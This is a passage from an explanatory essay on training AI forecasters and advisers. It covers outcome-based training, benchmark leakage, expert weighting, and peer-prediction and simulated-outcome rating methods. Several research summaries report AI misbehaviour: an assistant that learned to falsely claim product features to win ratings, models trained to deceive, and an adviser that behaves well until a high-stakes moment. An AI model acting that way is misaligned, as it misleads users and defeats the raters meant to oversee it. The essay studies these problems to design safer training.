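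If the coalition really has a 90% chance of falling and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 90%, the scores vary nine times as much when the government survives as when it falls. Dividing the scores by their spread therefore makes the rare, heavily penalized miss count for a ninth of what it should. Training then pushes the forecasts toward odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, instead of 9 to 1. The distortion grows as the forecasts rise, which pushes them closer to 100%.

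### Testing on past events

Researchers train and test forecasting models on past events so they don't have to wait for outcomes. The test is fair only if no information about the outcome reaches the model, and it can leak in several ways.

The model may have learned about the event in training. Developers don't always publish the date when a model's training data ends, and the model may not report it correctly. When Chandak and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, for this date, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. The researchers therefore tested only on events after the release date.

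A search can also reveal the answer, even with a date filter, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect which ones rank highest. Chandak and colleagues instead used monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model no news from the month before a question resolved.

More than 40% of the forecasting questions that passed the early filters contained their own answers, despite instructions to avoid this. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

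The choice of questions can leak information too. Suppose that in March a developer collects every settled question of the form "Will this government fall by June?" All of them will be about governments that have already fallen, so a model could do well by always answering yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

A few leaks can change the result when forecasters' scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on past events in which a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If the system read 20 results for each question and the leaks were spread at random, 28% of questions would have had at least one. Leaks on far fewer questions could account for a lead of 0.003.

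### AI forecasters and superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids these leaks by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some are based on data series (for example, whether protests in Niger will rise by 10%), and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every AI system on it.

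Superforecasters still led in April 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that their Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, while the best AI system's was 0.059. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. In early results from the data questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

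The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each set of questions was, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters had little chance to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while the company normally uses at least 16. Some AI systems may also be copying the market prices they receive. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

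Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market while superforecasters beat it. In September 2025, the superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market's forecast was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. That is weak evidence, because a correct forecast of 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.006 compared with a forecast of 92%.

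In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether ForecastBench entrants added anything to the market prices. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This part of the benchmark therefore doesn't prove that AI systems or superforecasters have better judgment than the market.

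A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids comparing AI systems with older human forecasts, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus's professionals win "by a large margin" is out of date.

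The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary short-range questions, so the investor can get a forecast of that quality for his six-month question without a panel. However, outcome-based training explains only part of this accuracy. Cassi's system, for example, combines several models and searches for and filters evidence extensively.

### How many outcomes are enough?

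A single outcome is a noisy measure of judgment. The noise averages out over many questions, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding reasoning for matching one outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened.

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two advisers forecasts better. One has a mean Brier score 0.02 better than the other's, and the difference between them on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. The expected gap reaches 95% significance when

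0.02 = 1.96 × 0.2/√n

which gives n = 384, or about 400 questions. Even then, luck would leave the measured gap short of significance half the time. The developer would need about 785 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The results from Turtel and colleagues fit this calculation, which gives a gap of 0.011 as the threshold for significance with 1,265 questions. Their trained model's lead over o1 was 0.011 before rounding and just reached significance, while another version's lead of 0.010 didn't. By the same calculation, confirming AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.003 would take about 17,000 questions.

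Several questions about the same crisis provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. If a developer asks whether a coalition will fall, whether its finance minister will resign and whether the budget will pass, one backroom deal could settle all three. Ye and colleagues allow for this by grouping forecasts by event when they calculate margins of error.

Using past events shortens the wait for outcomes only on short-range questions, so the difficulty Finnveden raises with forecasts beyond a year remains. ForecastBench includes some ten-year forecasting questions, the first of which will resolve in 2034.

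### What outcomes leave out

The outcome of the founder's decision won't show how the alternative would have turned out, and more data of the same kind won't solve that. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a simple case of this problem, a system that sends each message to one of several departments. The result shows whether the chosen department was right, but if it was wrong, the result doesn't show which one would have been right. With enough messages, the system can try every department, but the founder can't test her options this way because she can sell her company only once.

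A developer could instead ask for conditional forecasts, such as whether a founder's product will still exist in three years if she sells, and score those where the condition comes true. But founders who sell differ from those who don't. If they mostly sell when a big customer is about to leave, their products will often fail after the sale. A model could forecast this perfectly and still be wrong to tell the founder that selling would cause her product to fail.

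Measured outcomes also can't establish what an owner should want when she is deciding whether to sell her company. Suppose the company is worth $10 million to her if its largest customer stays and $4 million if it leaves, and the offer is $7.5 million. If the chance of losing the customer is p, keeping the company is worth 10 − 6p million dollars on average. Selling is worth more once p exceeds about 42%, so an adviser that can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance can settle the question, but only as far as money is concerned.

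Now suppose she would give up $2 million to protect her staff from the buyer. Keeping the company is then worth $(12 − 6p) million, so she should sell only if p exceeds 75%. No later event will show whether $2 million was the right figure.

If the developer chooses the measure for her and rewards the adviser for its clients' profits, the adviser learns to ignore the staff. If the developer instead rewards the adviser when clients later say they are glad they took its advice, the problem with approval returns, because the adviser can earn that reward by persuading them to be glad.

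### What AI advice did for people

A randomised trial can show how a group would have fared without the advice it received, though it can't show this for any one person. Chance decides who gets the advice, so a later difference between the two groups' averages is probably due to the advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, because the chatbot had made suggestions to them too. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% of people followed it.

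Discussing a problem did not measurably improve people's well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared.

The participants' own reports would have made the advice look better. On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't. But the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. A developer who had no control group and asked users weeks later whether the advice had helped could easily have concluded that it worked.

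Experts might have been too generous as well. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI answers above the most popular Reddit replies, including on effectiveness, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. This doesn't contradict the trial, which made no comparison with Reddit and measured whether people felt better after receiving advice, while the experts judged whether advice looked effective.

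The trial did use expert ratings to build a safety filter. Licensed professionals graded examples of advice for harm, and a small model trained on their grades distinguished safe from harmful advice 96% of the time. This model screened every message before participants saw it. After a manual review, Luettgau and colleagues judged 0.09% of the messages potentially harmful.

Participants in the trial had one short conversation with a model that is now old, mostly about fairly mild problems, and self-reported whether they had followed the advice. The trial can't rule out that longer help from a better model would do more.

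A trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs came closer to the founder's situation. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. They tracked revenue and profit for two months. On average, the mentor made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

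That average probably combines two opposite effects. With the mentor, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse, while those whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, although the evidence for the gain is weak.

Otis and colleagues first explained the difference by saying that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. It finds that neither the questions nor the advice explains the difference, which seems to come from the advice that owners chose to act on. The mentor offered three to five suggestions at a time, so owners could choose among them.

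An expert could not have predicted this by reading the mentor's answers, but outcome-based training would have struggled too. If a developer had rewarded each answer according to the owner's later profits, similar advice would have earned a high reward from one owner and a low one from another. With far more than 640 owners, the developer might have learned to give weaker businesses fewer suggestions or more help in choosing. A trial of this kind compares only one adviser with one alternative, whereas training requires thousands of comparisons.

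Financial advice is easier to check. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports research by Taha Choukhmane, who compared AI advice with what standard economic models recommend. Following the AI advice would bring people closer to the models' recommendations on saving and spending, but the AI systems were poor at rebalancing investments. This check is only as good as the models' assumptions about what people want.

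### Does forecasting skill carry over to advice?

Outcome-based training would be much more valuable if a model that learned to forecast coalitions also became better at advising founders. The evidence for this kind of transfer is strongest for skills close to the training task. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that a model trained on automatically generated questions also improved on 293 questions from Metaculus. But even a change of question format can limit transfer. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on questions with names and places as answers didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, so they included both formats in the final training.

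Their model's long-range forecasts became more consistent. A forecaster who thinks an event is more likely to happen by 2027 than by 2028, for example, is being inconsistent and has made a mistake, whatever happens. On two measures of consistency for events up to 2028, the model improved by 44% and 19%. Consistent forecasts can all be wrong, but the improvement is some evidence that short-range training helps with questions whose answers are years away.

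The same model's calibration gains from training on news events carried over further, to factual questions and to exam questions in science and other subjects. Better calibration could help an adviser express uncertainty when it's warranted, but unlike the founder's question, the test questions all have answer keys.

Conditional questions are closer to advice, and the results there are less encouraging. People at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) in November that the institute had found, about a year earlier, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

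The institute is also using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to test whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can compare what happens with and without the change. A model that forecasts well in Freeciv but can't predict the effect of a policy change probably can't help the founder predict the effect of a sale either.

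AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress, as people do. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test that trains a model on scored forecasts and then checks whether its advice on unscored questions has improved. Chandak and colleagues left even long written forecasts out of their training because it is unclear how to grade them. For advice like the founder's, the test would need a measure of quality other than later events, and the obvious candidate is a panel of experts.

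## How can expert ratings be made safer to train on?

A developer can make expert ratings safer to train on by choosing better experts, or by making it harder for a model to earn a high rating with bad advice, rather than just hiring well-known people and averaging their marks out of five.

### Weighting experts by their record

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of scoring experts on risks for which there is little data. Governments and international agencies have since used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning and a long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains that experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions, which are questions from their own field with known answers. Experts who do well on the calibration questions have their other answers weighted more heavily.

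For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the low one and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes the two scores used to weight experts. The first measures how well the true answers match the expert's stated probabilities. Over 20 questions, she should expect one true answer below her low estimate, nine between her low and middle estimates, nine between her middle and high estimates, and one above her high estimate. The second score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores and can be zero.

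To choose raters for the founder's question, a developer could ask candidates how many of 200 acquired software products were still on sale three years later. A lawyer who gave a confident but wrong answer would then have less influence on what the AI adviser learned.

The main evidence comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts gave ranges so poor that a standard statistical test would reject them. For each study, Cooke and colleagues set the experts' weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted panels had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the weighted panels were slightly less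 well calibrated.

The method also improved single-number forecasts, mostly by using the experts' full ranges rather than by weighting experts on their records. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle estimates, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with the weighted method. (This is a 39% reduction in error, not the 65% they report.) The simple average's error was also 1.46 times as large as that of a method that combined the full ranges with equal weights. Weighting the experts therefore removed only about 12% of the remaining error. A developer who asked for ranges and ignored the experts' records would get most of this improvement.

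The ranges help because averaging estimates can produce an answer nobody believes. Suppose one expert is almost sure that a number is between 0 and 1, and another is almost sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging their low and high numbers gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider nearly impossible. Combining the full ranges keeps both possibilities open. In one food-safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined ranges was close to the true answer of 200.

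### The dispute over Cooke's weights

After Cooke published his data in 2008, various researchers tried to test his method on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, according to *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013). Cooke and colleagues describe the early results as uneven. In one independent test, reported in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time and found that both Cooke's weights and equal weights did significantly better than the best expert alone.

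Critics have also asked whether experts' scores measure a lasting skill. An expert may do badly because she was tired, or because the organisers happened to pick questions she didn't know. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, each with a random mix of the panel's answers. If only luck separated the real experts, real panels should look like shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce only two or three such cases. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

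This shows only that experts differ, though they treat it as a strong argument against equal weights. A dozen questions may be too few to tell which experts are better. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, they recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Seven experts each had zero weight under some sets and all the weight under others. Dropping three questions could therefore change the adviser a developer gets from training on that panel's weighted ratings.

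Cooke's method reduces the influence of weak experts, but it could make the ratings easier to exploit. If one expert has all the weight, the model only needs to learn what that expert likes. The weights also reflect only the skills the test questions measure, which don't include weighing loyalty against money. Someone who forecasts well may still rate badly, so the developer could also have candidates rate old forecasts with known outcomes, then give more weight to the candidates whose ratings best separated the good forecasts from the bad.

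### Choosing cases on which raters have no view

Even skilled experts tend to favor answers they agree with. One remedy is to have them rate reasoning about cases on which they have no opinion. For example, a specialist in Italian politics could rate a forecast about a coalition in 1970s Finland. She has no forecast of her own to compare it with, so she has to look at how the forecaster used the evidence.

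The same approach might help train AI systems to do research that people can't yet do. Experts could reward careful reasoning on problems none of them had solved, even though nobody could grade the conclusions. Good habits learned on these problems might then carry over to other problems.

This remedy removes one bias, but it also means the raters know less about the subject. The professionals who heard Dr. Fox had no prior opinions about game theory, and they found his nonsense clear and stimulating. The specialist in Italian politics may not notice that the forecast leaves out Finland's most important party. A developer should therefore include cases whose outcomes she knows and the raters don't, and check whether the reasoning they liked led to better forecasts. If it didn't, she has little reason to trust their ratings on unsolved problems.

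### Scoring experts against one another

When there is no answer key, a developer can score experts by comparing their answers with one another. Rewarding agreement encourages experts to say what they think the majority will say. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) instead proposes rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose ten experts say whether the founder should sell and also predict how the others will answer. They typically predict that 25% will say "keep the company", but 40% do. "Keep" is 1.6 times as common as predicted, so it scores log 1.6, or 0.47. "Sell" is only 0.8 times as common as predicted, so it scores −0.22. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so an expert who favors keeping the company will expect that answer to be more common than her colleagues predict. She therefore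 does best by giving her real opinion, even if she knows she is in the minority.

The scores make it costly to hide disagreement, but an honest opinion can still be wrong.

Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to numerical forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested a version in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) in which the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and report honestly should do the same.

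An example from Karger and colleagues shows why that expectation matters. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all win by answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will get the same result, they have to do it too to win.

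Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten short-term questions about matters such as Covid cases and oil prices, with 1,284 online participants. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding a match.

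This was a favorable test because the superforecasters were themselves competing for an accuracy prize, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to be accurate too. A panel rating the founder's advice would have no similar incentive to be accurate.

Researchers can also use reciprocal scoring to ask about futures that nobody will see. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or policy combinations. The founder's panel could use the same method to estimate how her company would do if she sold it today and if she kept it.

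Agreement between teams can't reveal an error that both teams share. The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83, but their pooled forecasts of total deaths were much too low. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and 317,000 had died by the end of September.

Reciprocal scoring can penalize an expert for correcting a shared error. Suppose every expert on both teams believes there is a 20% chance that the buyer will close the founder's product. One expert then finds records that raise her estimate to 50%. Her squared distance from the other team's median is 0.09 if she reports 50% and zero if she reports 20%, so she scores better by keeping the discovery to herself.

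Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the records, the chance that all 50 miss them is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. With a panel of five, the chance is 59%. In an anonymous survey after the Covid tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

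These methods may still be useful for choosing raters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says that telling skill from luck takes around 100 questions, which took the Good Judgment Project nine months, and that comparing forecasters with one another could be quicker. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using reciprocal scoring to judge how insightful an explanation is. This would give raters a reason to read carefully, but also a reason to reward length if they know that their colleagues like long answers.

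### Peer prediction between AI models

A developer can also use AI models to score one another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, gave several models the same question. A separate judge model estimated the probability of model A's answer, first without help and then after reading model B's answer. Model B earned

score = log P(A's answer, given B's answer) − log P(A's answer)

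B earns 0.69 if its answer doubles the probability and loses 0.69 if its answer halves it. The reasoning is that someone who has solved a hard problem can often predict others' mistakes, but someone who hasn't solved it can't guess the solution.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a measure of its size) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it on peer-prediction scores from a judge with only 135 million parameters, and it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Training on a judge's direct verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

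Peer prediction worked less well with a more capable judge. In a separate test on individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a judge of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The larger judge's direct verdicts had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can work out the answer alone and so learns little from other models. That would explain a correlation near zero, but not why correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. A developer would have to test several judges on questions with known answers before using one on the founder's questions.

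The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across sets of questions, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people and models start from more similar assumptions in science and mathematics. The founder's question, on which experts disagree about what matters, is probably closer to the humanities.

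Shared error is a problem here too. With one judge, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half of a group of four, though a smaller judge still favored honest answers at that point. Honest models can also fail in this way, since several models trained on the same mistaken sources can make one another's answers easy to predict.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as she receives it has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence her guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by showing the rater a simulated outcome before she rates the advice.

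Liang and colleagues tested the idea on an AI shopping assistant. A shopper wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which of three products had it, because only the assistant could see all the features. A larger AI model played the shopper, simulated what happened after the purchase, and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers trained one assistant on choices made straight after the conversations and another on choices made after the simulated outcomes.

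As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and the benefit to shoppers fell. The assistant learned to say, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. The benefit in the table is −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, it is between 0 and 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest product with the feature.

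| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would have thought the two assistants equally good.

The simulated outcome depends on what the shopper buys, and the assistant can't give a television 8K resolution by saying it has it. Liang and colleagues point out that this protection works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant can't gain by misleading the shopper about them.

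The assistant can still learn the simulator's mistakes. If a simulator wrongly assumes that buyers usually keep the products they acquire, simulated founders who sell will consistently look happy. An assistant trained on their ratings will recommend selling too often, even if it deceives no one.

The shop was also an easy case, because the simulator could check a list to see whether the television had the feature. A human rater with the same list would have caught the lie at once. For the founder, the simulator would have to forecast what the buyer will do, what her largest customer will decide and how she will feel about both. Outcome-based training could improve some of those forecasts, though AI systems have done worse on conditional forecasting questions than on ordinary ones. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. All the ratings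 they trained on came from an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how well human experts would rate simulated outcomes.

Unlike real life, however, a good simulator could show an expert what happens both if the founder sells the company and if she keeps it. It could also run each choice many times, so the expert would be less likely to condemn sensible advice because of one unlucky result. The simulations could still miss rare disasters, so the expert should see the estimated risk as well as the simulated outcomes.

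### Giving raters a critic

A second AI model can look for faults, including omissions, before the expert rates an answer. It might point out that the buyer closed the last three companies it bought, which she would then only have to check. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and exposing the other's mistakes helps each one's case. Leong suggests training a model specifically to comment on signs of flattery or manipulation.

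This help is most useful when the expert can verify the criticism. An expert can easily check a list of closed companies, but if one model predicts that the founder will regret selling and the other predicts that she won't, the expert may choose the more persuasive one. Two models that make the same mistake won't correct each other. If the developer trains the critic on whether experts found its comments useful, the critic can learn to make good answers look suspicious.

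In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden wants to compare how well AI systems persuade people of true claims with how well they persuade people of anything. A critic that made experts more likely to accept every answer would do badly on that comparison. A critic that made them reject everything might also do badly, if they ended up doubting true claims as often as false ones.

### Testing raters with misleading advisers

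Finnveden's proposed tests could show how easily a deliberately misleading adviser can fool a panel. If the adviser succeeds, he would distrust AI advice on medium-range questions as well as long-range ones. He would probably also distrust short-range advice in rare, high-stakes situations, because an AI system could behave well until it recognised such a situation.

For the founder's question, the misleading adviser might use only true statements, giving the price, the tax saving and the buyer's plans for growth but leaving out the three closed companies. A developer would mix such answers with honest ones and see which the experts approved. She could then repeat the test with a critic, or with more time per answer, to see which form of help reduced mistakes.

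She would also have to count how often the experts rejected good answers. Suppose they catch 80% of the misleading answers and wrongly flag 10% of the honest ones. If half the test answers are misleading, 89% of the experts' flags are correct. If only 2% of the answers in training are misleading, just 14% of the same experts' flags are correct. A model trained on their ratings might learn to avoid whatever made honest answers look suspicious, such as mentioning an unusual risk.

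A panel that fails such a test probably shouldn't supervise training. Passing is weaker evidence, since it only shows that the panel resisted the tricks one team thought of. The model being trained may learn others, so the developer would need to repeat the test with that model's answers.

### Imitating wise people

The remedies so far keep the rating and try to improve it. Leong's alternative is to imitate people who seem wise. The developer would train a separate model for each person, first on ordinary text, then on serious essays and discussions, and finally on that person's own words. Ideally, the developer would use no reinforcement learning.

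This would address disagreement by keeping each person's views separate. The founder could consult an imitation of an investor and another of someone who had spent years caring for employees, and watch them argue. Leong thinks their disagreements would remind the founder not to trust either too much, whereas people might accept the advice of a single "wise" AI uncritically. Users could also easily see that someone had chosen whom to imitate. A developer who trains on a panel's average makes a similar choice, but it is harder to see.

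The developer can check a model's imitation of someone who has died by holding back some of the person's writing and testing whether the model predicts it. If the person is alive, Leong suggests also asking them about cases where the model is unsure what they would say, having them reconsider apparent contradictions, and getting them to explain steps they would normally take for granted.

But a model can imitate a person without acquiring her judgment. Most of the words in an essay reflect its subject and style, and only a few show how the writer weighed competing considerations. A model could therefore predict the text well and still reach different conclusions than the writer would about a new case. It might give the founder a famous investor's folksy sayings without his caution. If the developer asks the investor to check the answers, he may approve ones that sound like him but more eloquent,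 and the developer would again be training on ratings. Leong also warns that paying people for material could push them towards saying what the developer wants, though less than paying them to rate answers by the company's standards.

The choice of people to imitate also limits this approach. Wise people may refuse to take part, and even the wisest can be inconsistent. A historical figure's advice may not suit a software company. Leong hopes that imitations could surpass the people they are based on by receiving new information and debating one another, but then the developer can no longer check an imitation's answer by asking what the person would have said.

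Leong has since become less committed to imitation. After leading a research project on wise AI advisers, Leong still finds imitation particularly promising but now wants people to explore many approaches and to pursue theory and practical work at the same time. Leong didn't rule out training on ratings in the original essay either, and suspected the best version would combine the various safeguards, or "smash all of these different methods together and hope for the best".
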